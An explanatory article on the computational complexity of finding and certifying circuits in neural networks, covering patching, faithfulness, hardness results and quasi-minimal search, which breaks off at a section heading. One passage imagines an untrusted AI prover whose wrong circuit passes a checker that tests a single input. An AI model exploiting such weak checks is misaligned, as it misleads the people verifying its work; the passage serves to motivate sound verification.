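# The computational complexity of finding circuits in neural networks and certifying explanations of them

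## What an explanation claims and how its cost is measured

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. Training sets the numbers inside a network automatically, and nobody records what each one is for, so researchers look for structure afterwards. Much of this work is circuit discovery, the search for a small part of the network, called a circuit, that produces a given behaviour. Engineers hope to use circuits to find vulnerabilities in a model, edit its behaviour, or remove parts it does not need.

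Whether we can explain large networks by finding circuits in them depends partly on how much computation this takes. Computational complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) applies it systematically to the search for circuits. Such an analysis requires an exact statement of what the explanation claims, and claims about the same circuit can vary greatly in strength.

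### A network with four neurons

A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of neurons in one direction. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Large language models contain blocks of similar layers alongside other components.

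Take a network with three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1. It has three hidden neurons, a, b and c, and one output neuron, y:

- a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)
- c = ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)
- y = 1 if a + b + c > 0, and 0 otherwise

The three inputs are each 0 or 1, so there are eight possible combinations. Neuron a is positive when the first two inputs are both 1, neuron b when all three are 1, and neuron c when the third is 1 and the others are 0. The last two columns of the table show the results when only neuron a computes its normal value.

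| Input x₁x₂x₃ | a | b | c | Network's output | Only a, others set to zero | Only a, others set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A circuit is a subset of a network's components. The analyst chooses the level of detail, so the components are neurons here but convolution filters, attention heads or the connections between parts in other work. Every circuit in this example keeps the inputs and the output neuron, so {a} denotes the circuit whose only hidden neuron is a.

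Running a circuit requires choosing what the neurons outside it contribute, because the sum in y still has three terms. Replacing their activations (the numbers that neurons produce) with other values is called patching. The simplest replacement is zero. Others are the neuron's mean activation over some set of inputs and its activation on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the last method, in which activations saved from one run overwrite those in a later run.

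The choice of patching can greatly change how well a circuit matches the network. With zeros in place of b and c, circuit {a} gives the network's output on seven of the eight inputs. If b and c are instead replaced by their means over the eight inputs, which are both 1/8, the sum in y is always at least 1/4. The output is then always 1, and the same circuit agrees with the network on only three inputs. The threshold at zero makes this network unusually sensitive to the choice, but the problem is general. Critics of zero patching object that zero is an arbitrary value, which the neuron may never have taken during training. A statement that a circuit reproduces a behaviour is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the patching. The example uses zero patching from here on.

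### What counts as a match

A circuit is faithful if its output matches the full network's on a stated set of inputs, either exactly or within a stated tolerance. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) require the distance between the circuit's output and the network's to be at most δ on every input in the set. Whether a circuit meets this requirement can depend on whether the output is measured before or after the final threshold. Circuit {a, c} matches the network's final output on all eight inputs, but before the threshold the two sums differ by 1 on input 111, where the network adds b and the circuit does not.

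Other definitions compare overall performance. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a circuit is faithful if the full network's score on a task exceeds the circuit's by no more than ε. This is convenient for large test sets, but it can hide inputs on which the circuit and the network disagree. Suppose the task for the example network is to output 1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. The network gets only 001 wrong, and circuit {a} gets every input right. The circuit therefore scores higher than the network and passes for any ε, but it leaves out the one neuron responsible for the network's only mistake, so it would not help someone who wanted the explanation in order to find mistakes.

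Another measure, used in *Who Wins the Conflict* (2026), gives partial credit. It pairs a clean input, which triggers the behaviour, with a counterfactual input, which serves as a baseline and supplies the patched values. The score is the circuit's gain over the baseline divided by the full network's gain. With 000 as the baseline, {a} scores 1 when the clean input is 110 and 0 when it is 001. Scores between 0 and 1 are common in real models, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) endorses the view that faithfulness is a continuum. Complexity questions are posed as yes-or-no problems, so one must first fix a threshold for the score.

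### Three claims about one circuit

Write N(x) for the network's output on input x and C(x) for the output of circuit {a}. Consider three claims.

1. On input 110, C(x) = N(x).
2. For most inputs x from a given distribution, C(x) = N(x).
3. For all inputs x, C(x) = N(x).

The first claim is true, and two runs are enough to verify it. It is a local claim, meaning it covers one input or a finite list of inputs. It establishes only one thing about inputs in general, which is that the circuit and the network agree on at least one of them.

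Whether the second claim is true depends on the input distribution, even when the network and circuit stay the same. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the circuit agrees with the network 87.5% of the time. If half of the inputs in practice are 001, it agrees at most half the time.

The third claim is global, meaning it covers every possible input. The single input 001 refutes it. Programs that verify neural networks search for this kind of counterexample. In Hadad and colleagues' formulation, the program receives a condition on the inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, and must determine whether any input meets the condition and produces an unsafe output. For a circuit, the "unsafe" outcome is a disagreement with the network.

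With three inputs of 0 or 1, eight comparisons are enough to check a global claim. With 100 such inputs, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ cases to compare. If the inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, they can't all be listed, and agreement at one point may be little evidence of agreement nearby. For example, circuit {a} matches the network at 000, but if x₃ rises from 0 to 0.01, the network outputs 1 while the circuit outputs 0. The two disagree wherever x₃ is larger than x₁ + x₂, which is a sixth of the volume of the input cube.

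A global claim about infinitely many inputs can nevertheless have a short proof that doesn't require running the network on any of them. For example, circuit {a, c} matches the network everywhere in that cube. If b is positive, then x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 2. Since x₃ is at most 1, x₁ + x₂ must be greater than 1, so a is positive too. Removing b therefore never changes whether the sum in y is above zero.

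### Finding an explanation and checking one

Finding a circuit and checking a given circuit are separate problems that can require different amounts of computation. The example network has three hidden neurons and therefore eight possible circuits, counting the one that keeps no hidden neurons. A network with 100 hidden neurons has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible circuits, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Checking one circuit on one input takes one run of the network and one run of the circuit.

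The difference matters most when the explanation comes from an untrusted source. Suppose an AI system, the prover, writes the explanation, and a small trusted program, the checker, accepts or rejects it. If checking the explanation requires repeating the search, the prover's work saves the checker no computation. If checking takes little computation, the checker can be used no matter how large or opaque the prover is, because acceptance depends on the check and not on the prover's honesty or skill.

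This works only if the check covers the claim people care about. Suppose the checker runs only input 111. The prover can then submit circuit {b} and explain that the network responds only when all three inputs are 1. Circuit {b} outputs 1 on 111, so the check passes. But the explanation is wrong, because the network also outputs 1 on 110, where b is zero. An honest prover could make the same mistake if it searched for a circuit using only that input.

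For a global claim, the prover has to supply a certificate as well as the circuit. A certificate is data that lets someone else confirm a claim without repeating the search behind it. The argument about b in the previous section can serve as a certificate for {a, c}, because the checker only has to verify two inequalities. A large network may not have a certificate that short.

Computation is usually measured in forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on one input. Adolfi and colleagues use this unit to compare search procedures, and it has the advantage of not depending on the hardware. With zero patching, a comparison on one input takes two forward passes. Patching with values from another input takes a third to record them, although one recording can serve many comparisons. The proof for {a, c} worked directly on the weights and used no forward passes, so arithmetic operations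 are a better unit for proofs of that kind. A forward pass through the example network, which has twelve weights, takes twelve multiplications and about as many additions, so converting between the two units is easy.

### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of the problem, rather than the exact number for any single network. Here the size, n, is the length of a full description of the network and anything else given as part of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most proportional to nᶜ for some fixed c. Theorists treat problems with polynomial-time algorithms as tractable and classify the rest by the kind of evidence that would settle them. In the table, inputs consist of 0s and 1s, and a circuit "matches" when its output exactly equals the network's.

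| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time | Does {a} match the network on input 110? |
| NP | Questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that one can check in polynomial time | Is there a circuit with at most k hidden neurons that matches on 110? |
| coNP | Questions for which every "no" has such evidence | Does {a} match on every input? |
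| Σ₂ᵖ | Questions of the form "is there an A such that, for all B, a polynomial-time test succeeds?" | Is there a circuit with at most k hidden neurons that matches on every input? |
| #P | Counting questions: how many pieces of valid evidence does an NP question have? | How many of the eight circuits match on 111? |

The evidence for the NP example is the circuit. For the coNP example, it is a single input on which the two disagree, such as 001. The answer to the counting question is six, because every circuit that keeps a or b qualifies. An exact version of "for most" is also a counting question, about the number of inputs on which the circuit matches.

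Σ₂ᵖ is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, in which each level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all". NP and coNP make up the first level. In the example network, the answer to the Σ₂ᵖ question is no for k = 1 and yes for k = 2, because {a, c} qualifies. Even when given {a, c}, the checker still has to decide whether that circuit matches on every input, which is itself a coNP question.

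Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems using reductions, which translate one problem into another in polynomial time so that an answer to the second quickly yields an answer to the first. The classic starting point is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula satisfies all its clauses, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or".

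A ReLU network can compute such a formula. A neuron with weight −1 and bias 1 computes "not". A neuron with m inputs, all of weight 1, and bias −(m − 1) computes "and"; neurons a and b are examples, with two and three inputs. Together, these two kinds of neuron can compute "or". Any 3-SAT formula can therefore be converted into a network of roughly proportional size that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. A fast method for deciding whether some input makes a network output 1 would then solve 3-SAT fast.

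A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. 3-SAT is one example. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete. The question about the network's output is NP-hard, and it is also in NP because a "yes" answer can be checked by running one forward pass on a suitable input. Hardness and completeness are defined the same way for the other classes, and Adolfi and colleagues proved such results for many questions about circuits.

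An NP-hard problem may still be manageable when some feature of it is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable relative to a parameter k if an algorithm solves it in f(k)·nᶜ steps on inputs of size n, where f can grow arbitrarily fast but c does not depend on k. For example, finding a circuit with exactly 10 hidden neurons out of 1,000 by trying every combination means checking about 2.6 × 10²³ candidates. With k = 10, an algorithm that needed 2ᵏ steps for each of the 1,000 neurons would finish in about a million steps. W[1]-hardness is evidence that a problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm. A problem that is W[1]-hard relative to k is not fixed-parameter tractable unless the classes FPT and W[1] coincide, which specialists doubt. If the circuit search were W[1]-hard relative to circuit size, restricting it to small circuits would not make it manageable in general.

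All of these statements concern the worst case. A hardness theorem rules out an algorithm that is fast on every network, but it is compatible with easy answers for many networks, including the one above, which anybody can work through by hand. The theorems also depend on the unproved assumption that P differs from NP. If the two were equal, the entire polynomial hierarchy, including Σ₂ᵖ, would collapse into P. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has been refuted, but the algorithm that refuted it still takes more than polynomial time and leaves P versus NP open.

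## Which questions about circuits are hard to answer

A search can be easy even when it has a huge number of candidates. An engineer who wants to connect 20 towns by cable, with no loops, can choose among about 2.6 × 10²³ layouts, but can find the cheapest one by repeatedly adding the cheapest cable that joins two towns not yet connected, even indirectly. A search for circuits is hard only if it has no such shortcut. Adolfi and colleagues worked out which questions about circuits have shortcuts and which have none if standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP hold. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are feed-forward networks like the four-neuron example.

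### Seven things to ask about a network

The small example network illustrates each question. In it, a is active when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, b when all three inputs are 1, and c when only x₃ is 1. The network outputs 1 if any of them is active.

A sufficient circuit reproduces the network's output when everything outside it is set to zero. As before, it keeps every input and output neuron. The question is usually whether there is a sufficient circuit with at most k neurons. On input 111, where a and b are both active, either {a} or {b} is sufficient.

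Ablation means removing neurons to see whether the network's output changes. The question is whether removing some set of at most k neurons changes it. On 110, removing a is enough. On 111, both a and b have to be removed, because the output stays the same if either one remains. The global version is stricter, since the same set has to change the output on every input. The example network has no such set, because all three hidden neurons are already at zero on 000 and removing them has no effect.

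Clamping holds the chosen neurons at a fixed value instead of removing them. On input 000, holding any one hidden neuron at 1 changes the output from 0 to 1.

Patching means recording a network's activations on one input, y, and copying some of them into a run on another input, x. The patching question is whether copying the values of some set of at most k neurons makes the network output on x what it outputs on y. For example, if x is 000 and y is 110, copying the value of a is enough. The local version requires one set to work for every x in a finite list, and the global version requires it to work for every possible x.

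A necessary circuit is a set of hidden neurons that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit. On 111 the set {a, b} is necessary, because every sufficient circuit contains a or b. Removing an entire necessary circuit breaks every sufficient circuit, including any backups, which is useful to someone who wants to change a behaviour.

The robustness question is whether the output stays the same no matter which k or fewer neurons one removes from a chosen region H of the network. On 111, with H = {a, b}, the answer is yes for k = 1 and no for k = 2. If H is the whole network, this is the ablation question with the answers reversed, because the network is robust to k removals exactly when no ablation set of size k or less exists.

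The remaining question is which neurons respond to one concept. Neuroscientists call these gnostic or grandmother neurons. The analyst supplies some inputs that show the concept, some that do not, and a threshold t. A neuron qualifies if its activation is at least t on every supplied input that shows the concept and below t on every other supplied input. In the example, c qualifies for the concept "only x₃ is 1" with t = 1.

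### How hard each question is

The table shows how hard Adolfi and colleagues found each question to be. Circuits can have at most k neurons unless the row is labeled "any size", and "open" marks the cases they did not settle.

| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Minimal sufficient circuit | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Minimal sufficient circuit, any size | Open | Open |
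| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit, any size | P | Open |
| Number of sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Quasi-minimal patching, any size | P | Open |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
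| Robustness, small region H | Fixed-parameter tractable | Open, but fixed-parameter tractable if the inputs are also few |
| Neurons for one concept | P | Open |

Most of these questions are hard. The search for a circuit is still NP-complete even when patching copies values from another input instead of setting them to zero.

Concept neurons are easy to find because each neuron can be judged separately. The analyst runs the network once on each supplied input, records the activations and discards any neuron whose activations fall on the wrong side of the threshold. With 500 inputs this takes 500 forward passes, regardless of the number of neurons. This shows only correlation, since a neuron can respond to a concept without affecting the output. The problem would stay tractable if one also required that silencing the neuron change the behaviour.

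### One input and all inputs

For a single input (the first row of the table), checking a proposed circuit requires counting its neurons and running it once, so the only hard part is finding it.

Even after finding the right circuit, one must check it against every possible input to answer the global question, and this check is itself hard. Suppose a network computes a logical formula, and its last hidden neuron carries the formula's value to the output. Removing that neuron leaves a circuit that always outputs 0, which matches the network on every input exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. A fast method for checking global claims would therefore also give a fast method for recognising unsatisfiable formulas, which is a coNP-complete problem.

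Showing that the check is hard is not enough to prove that the search as a whole sits at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The proof uses a different logic problem. It starts from a formula that is true under every assignment and consists of terms joined by "or", where each term joins three variables or their negations by "and". The problem is to decide whether one can keep only k of the terms and still have a formula that is always true. For example, with shorter terms, "x₁, or not x₁, or both x₁ and x₂" is still always true without its last term.

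The corresponding network has two neurons for each term, plus neurons for the variables and their negations. One further neuron ensures that if a circuit drops any neuron for a variable or its negation, every term switches off on some input. A circuit can therefore become smaller only by dropping terms. It matches the network on every input exactly when every assignment still makes at least one of the terms it keeps true. The problem about formulas is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so the circuit problem is too.

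This difference matters in practice because any problem in NP can be translated efficiently into the satisfiability problem (SAT), the general form of 3-SAT, for which programmers have built solvers that often work well. An analyst could use these solvers to look for a small local circuit, ablation set or patch. No such efficient translation exists for global sufficient circuits unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The algorithm with which OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not make SAT solvers any faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

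Adolfi and colleagues also use the gap to explain interpretability illusions, in which a circuit seems faithful on a dataset but fails elsewhere. A method that tests a few inputs solves the local problem, and its solution may not solve the global one. They call this explanation partial, which seems right, because the gap shows why fast methods cannot guarantee global faithfulness but does not predict which circuits will fail or how badly. They conjecture that the same gap exists for the other questions in the table. The global versions of ablation, clamping and patching are known to be NP-hard and no harder than Σ₂ᵖ, but their exact complexity is unknown.

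Two rows are exceptions to the pattern. Checking that a circuit is necessary is hard even for a single input, because one has to compare it with every sufficient circuit, and there may be exponentially many. Robustness does not move up a level when the claim becomes global. The global claim covers all removals and all inputs, so one harmful removal on one input is enough to refute it.

### From a graph to a network

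The proof that finding a small local circuit is NP-hard is a simple reduction from CLIQUE, a standard NP-complete problem. CLIQUE is the problem of deciding whether a graph contains a clique of k vertices, which is a set of k vertices with an edge between every two.

Take a graph with four vertices, numbered 1 to 4, and four edges: 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. With k = 3, the question is whether the graph contains a triangle. The reduction turns this graph into a network with four layers:

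- one input neuron, which receives the value 1;
- four vertex neurons, each of which copies the input;
- four edge neurons, each of which adds the values of its two vertices, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so that it is active only if both vertices are;
- one output neuron, which adds the edge neurons, subtracts 2 and outputs 1 if the result is positive.

In general the output neuron subtracts k(k − 1)/2 − 1, which is one less than the number of edges in a clique of k vertices. In the full network all four edge neurons equal 1, so the sum is 4 − 2 = 2 and the output is 1.

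A sufficient circuit with at most eight neurons can have at most six besides the input and output neurons. At least three of these must be active edge neurons, because two would give 2 − 2 = 0, so at most three can be vertex neurons. Each edge neuron needs both of its vertices, so the circuit must contain three edges among only three vertices, which form a triangle. Here, keeping vertices 1, 2 and 3 and the edges between them gives such a circuit, with a sum of 3 − 2 = 1.

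If edge 1–4 replaces edge 1–3, the graph becomes a square, which has no triangle. The full network still outputs 1. Any three edges of the square touch all four vertices, so the smallest sufficient circuit has nine neurons, and the answer for a budget of eight is no.

| | Graph with a triangle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 1–4 |
| Sum at the output neuron, full network | 2 | 2 |
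| Vertices needed for three edges | 3 | 4 |
| Smallest sufficient circuit | 8 neurons | 9 neurons |
| Sufficient circuit with at most 8 neurons? | Yes | No |

A triangle is easy to find in a graph this small, but finding a k-clique gets harder as k grows. Building the network takes little time for any graph, so a fast general method for finding small circuits would also find large cliques fast. The network has a single input neuron, and the only difficulty is choosing which neurons to keep. On input 0, the network and all its circuits output 0, so the same construction also shows that the global problem is NP-hard.

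### Small circuits in shallow networks

The problem remains hard even when the network has few layers and the circuit is small, as the clique network shows. That network always has four layers, one input, one output and weights of 1. Its biases and the size of the circuit depend only on k. For a clique of ten vertices, the budget is 45 + 10 + 2 = 57 neurons, however many vertices the graph has.

An algorithm that was fast whenever all these quantities were small would therefore be a fixed-parameter algorithm for CLIQUE relative to k, and CLIQUE is W[1]-hard relative to k. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard relative to all of them together: the network's depth, number of inputs and outputs, and largest weight and bias, and the corresponding features of the circuit, including its width and size. They prove similar results for the other hard questions.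 Patching is W[2]-hard, which suggests it is even harder. These problems remain hard in shallow networks. The proofs cover sufficient circuits in networks with two hidden layers, ablation with three, and both clamping and finding the fewest input values that fix a decision with one.

Adolfi and colleagues leave the total number of neurons off that list because bounding it makes the problems trivially tractable. With n neurons, one can try all 2ⁿ circuits. Bounding depth and width together has the same effect, since their product limits the number of neurons. Trying every circuit is practical for networks of 20 or 30 neurons, but for larger ones only if the analyst groups neurons into a few large components.

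These results assume that FPT and W[1] are different. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since been refuted, implied the stronger statement that any algorithm for finding a clique of k vertices among n needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power roughly proportional to k. Computational Complexity lists this statement among the results that depended on the hypothesis, so it has lost its basis. The hardness results for circuits need only the weaker assumption, which the refutation does not overturn.

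### Counting circuits

A hard search can still often succeed if there are many solutions. If half of all 50-neuron circuits in a network were sufficient, an analyst could pick some at random and soon find one. It would therefore be useful to know how many sufficient circuits there are before searching.

Counting sufficient circuits is also hard. The clique construction matches each clique to exactly one circuit, so a method for counting circuits would also count cliques. The network built from the graph with one triangle has one sufficient circuit of eight neurons. Adding the two missing edges connects all four vertices to one another, which gives the graph four triangles and the new network four such circuits. The local counting problem is #P-complete and the global one is #P-hard. Fixing the depth and the other features listed above does not help, because both problems are also hard for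 #W[1], the counting counterpart of W[1]. Counting minimal circuits is #P-hard too.

#P-hardness is a stronger barrier than NP-hardness. By Toda's theorem, a fast method for solving #P problems would also give a fast method for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including the Σ₂ᵖ question about global circuits. Having many circuits would make it easier to find one, but each would be a competing explanation of the same behaviour.

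### Five ways to settle for less

An analyst may not need the smallest sufficient circuit. If that circuit has 50 neurons, for example, five kinds of approximate method would each be useful in a different way.

1. An additive approximation returns a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons. If that number were 10, the circuit would have at most 60 neurons, and the excess would stay at 10 or less in a network a thousand times larger.
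2. A polynomial-time approximation scheme lets the analyst choose the precision. A margin of 10% would give at most 55 neurons and a margin of 2% at most 51. The running time is polynomial for each margin but can rise steeply as the margin shrinks.
3. A method that is always fast and wrong in only a small number of cases would suit somebody who analyses many networks and can accept a few mistakes.
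4. A randomised method that is always fast and has a high probability of being right on any given network would let the analyst reduce the risk of error by repeating it.
5. A method that is always right and has a high probability of being fast would sometimes make the analyst wait, but the answer would be reliable.

Adolfi and colleagues rule out all five types of approximation for sufficient circuits, ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits, in both local and global versions. The result on approximation schemes for sufficient circuits follows from a detailed reduction and assumes only that P ≠ NP. The evidence against the three probabilistic methods is weaker, because the argument is a sketch that relies on further conjectures about complexity classes.

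The results also differ in which approximations they rule out. For ablation, clamping and patching, no fast method can guarantee a set within any constant factor of the smallest, unless FPT equals W[1]. The same is true for necessary circuits, unless P equals NP. For sufficient circuits, the proof rules out fast methods that get arbitrarily close to the smallest size. It does not rule out one that guarantees, for example, a circuit at most twice the smallest size, which many analysts would accept.

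### Small and minimal are different

A circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. A minimal circuit isn't necessarily the smallest in the network, since the same network can contain one minimal circuit of 300 neurons and another of 50. Counting a local circuit's neurons and running it once is enough to confirm that it has at most k neurons and is sufficient. Confirming that it is minimal requires showing that every smaller subset of its neurons is insufficient, and a circuit with 40 removable neurons has about 1.1 × 10¹² such subsets.

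It is tempting to remove the neurons one at a time and declare the circuit minimal if every removal breaks it. This test can go wrong because some neurons suppress others. Consider a network with a single input x, set to 1, and five hidden neurons:

- p = x, q = x and r = x
- u = ReLU(2p + 2q − 2)
- v = ReLU(3r − p − q)
- the output is 1 if u + v > 2, and 0 otherwise

| Hidden neurons kept | u | v | u + v | Output |
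|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All but p, or all but q | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All but r | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All but u | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All but v | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only r and v | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Removing any one of the five neurons changes the output, so each is a breaking point. Yet r and v are sufficient by themselves. Neurons p and q activate u but inhibit v, and when p, q and u are all removed, v's activation is large enough to produce the output alone. An analyst who tested every neuron individually would report a circuit more than twice as large as necessary.

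The question "is this circuit minimal?" is in coNP, because a smaller sufficient circuit inside it is short evidence for "no". The table nevertheless lists the search for a minimal local circuit within a budget as NP-complete, just like the search for any sufficient circuit within that budget. This is because every sufficient circuit contains a minimal one, so a minimal circuit of at most k neurons exists whenever a sufficient one does. One open case is whether a minimal circuit can be found quickly when its size does not matter.

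### One known breaking point

Adolfi and colleagues avoid these obstacles by looking for a quasi-minimal circuit, which must be sufficient but needs only at least one known breaking point. Formally, the answer is a circuit C and a neuron v in C such that C(x) = N(x), but removing v from C changes the output. The other neurons in C may or may not be needed.

Such a circuit is quick to find. If we remove the neurons one at a time, in any order, the output matches the network's when nothing is missing but not when everything is. So at some step, removing one more neuron must turn a match into a mismatch. That neuron is a breaking point, and binary search can locate it without trying every step.

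With 1,024 neurons, the first check removes the first 512. If the output still matches, the search continues between 512 and 1,024 removals; otherwise, it continues between 0 and 512. Each check halves the interval, and 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so ten checks are enough. If the match lasts until the 700th removal and fails at the 701st, the search goes as follows:

| Check | Neurons removed | Output matches? | Interval left |
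|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 512–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 512–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 640–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 640–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 672–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 688–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 696–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Yes | 700–704 |
| 9 | 702 | No | 700–702 |
| 10 | 701 | No | 700–701 |

The search found a circuit of 324 neurons, in which the 701st neuron in the order is a breaking point. It took ten forward passes, plus one to record the network's own output. Removing neurons can restore a match, so the output may switch between matching and not matching several times along the order. The method still works, because it only has to find one place where a match turns into a mismatch.

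The quality of the resulting circuit depends heavily on the order in which neurons are removed. In the first example network on input 111, removing neurons in the order a, b, c gives the circuit {b, c}, in which b is the breaking point and c is superfluous. The order c, a, b gives {b} alone. An analyst can use weights or gradients to guess which neurons matter least and remove those first. Better guesses tend to give smaller circuits, but this is not guaranteed.

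The method also depends on the network's output differing from the original at the end of the removal order. On input 000, the first example network outputs 0 even after all its hidden neurons are removed. The only breaking point is then the output neuron itself, which explains nothing. The method gives informative answers when the behaviour requires the hidden neurons.

The same idea works for patching. The search starts with no neurons patched and ends with all of them patched, when the network produces the output recorded on y. Binary search finds two neighbouring sets such that patching the larger one produces this target output on every input in the list, and patching the smaller one fails to do so on at least one input. With 1,024 neurons, the search takes about ten checks, so 50 inputs require about 500 forward passes. The global versions of both problems remain open, because each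 check would have to cover every possible input.

### Testing a small region

Checking robustness is manageable when the region H is small, because one can try every way of removing neurons from it. Ten neurons have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and each takes one forward pass to test on a given input. With 20 neurons the number is about a million, and with 40 about a trillion. The size of the rest of the network affects only how long each pass takes, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable with the size of H as the parameter.

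This is useful when researchers worry that a search has excluded components that matter as backups. An analyst who suspects ten excluded neurons can test all their combinations and get an exact answer for a given input. If the network has few possible inputs, the analyst can do this for all of them. With ten binary inputs and ten suspect neurons, that takes about a million runs.

### What greedy tools find

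Researchers already use fast methods to find circuits in real models. One of the best known is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It tries removing each component of a network in turn and puts the component back if the behaviour changes by more than a small amount. Adolfi and colleagues point out that ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the problems they proved hard, such as finding a minimal sufficient circuit. They argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits and that this explains why it often gives interesting results.

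This account also fits the complaints about circuit-finding tools. Circuits may fail on inputs that weren't tested, because the methods solve only local problems. They may contain many unnecessary parts, because quasi-minimality guarantees only that at least one part is necessary. Results may vary between tasks and settings, because they depend on the order in which parts are removed and on similar choices.

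The argument is plausible, but it is an interpretation of earlier experiments, not a new test. A polynomial-time method can also solve many individual cases of a hard problem, and ACDC tolerates small changes in behaviour, whereas the formal problem requires an exact match. A greedy tool can also achieve more than quasi-minimality. If it repeats its pass until it can remove no single component, every remaining component is a breaking point. But on the network with neurons p, q, r, u and v, it would stop immediately and keep all five. Hadad and colleagues study stronger kinds of minimality that a search can certify.

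Adolfi and colleagues state several limits of their results. Some of their constructions, including the clique network, use binary inputs and outputs. They expect that continuous outputs would often make no difference, but they suggest studying circuits whose outputs are close to the network's as another kind of approximation. Their five approximations all require the circuit's output to equal the network's and relax either the circuit's size or the method's reliability, whereas analysts of real models usually accept a close output. The theorems also describe the worst case, and the questions may be easier to answer for trained networks.

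The theorems apply to perceptrons but not to whole transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Transformers contain perceptron blocks, so the hardness results are relevant to any search for circuits among the neurons of those blocks. ACDC and many other tools instead describe a model in terms of attention heads or connections between larger parts, and the results do not directly cover circuits of these kinds. The binary search is easier to apply to transformers because it only needs to run the network with some components removed or patched. It takes about ten checks for 1,024 attention heads, the same as for 1,024 neurons.

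## Explaining a decision by its inputs

A circuit explains an output in terms of the network's parts. Another common type of explanation names the input features that decided the output, such as the pixels that made a classifier label an image as a 7. Such explanations also work for models without neurons, such as decision trees, so researchers have used them to compare how hard different kinds of model are to explain.

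### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of input features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. Formally, a set of features S is a sufficient reason for the output N(x) of a network N on input x if N(z) = N(x) for every input z that agrees with x on S.

Suppose a bank's loan model has four features, each 0 or 1. They record whether an applicant owns property (x₁), has a steady job (x₂), has savings (x₃) and has a clean credit record (x₄). The model outputs 1, for approval, if x₁ is 1 or if x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all 1.

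| Applicant x₁x₂x₃x₄ | Output | Sufficient reasons with no superfluous feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 1 | {x₁}; {x₂, x₃, x₄} |
| 0111 | 1 | {x₂, x₃, x₄} |
| 0011 | 0 | {x₁, x₂} |
| 0000 | 0 | {x₁, x₂}; {x₁, x₃}; {x₁, x₄} |

A reason with no superfluous feature is subset-minimal. Like a minimal circuit, it need not be the smallest. For applicant 1111, {x₂, x₃, x₄} is subset-minimal, but {x₁} is a smaller reason. People usually prefer the smallest reason because it is the easiest to read and rules out the most alternatives.

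### Three kinds of model

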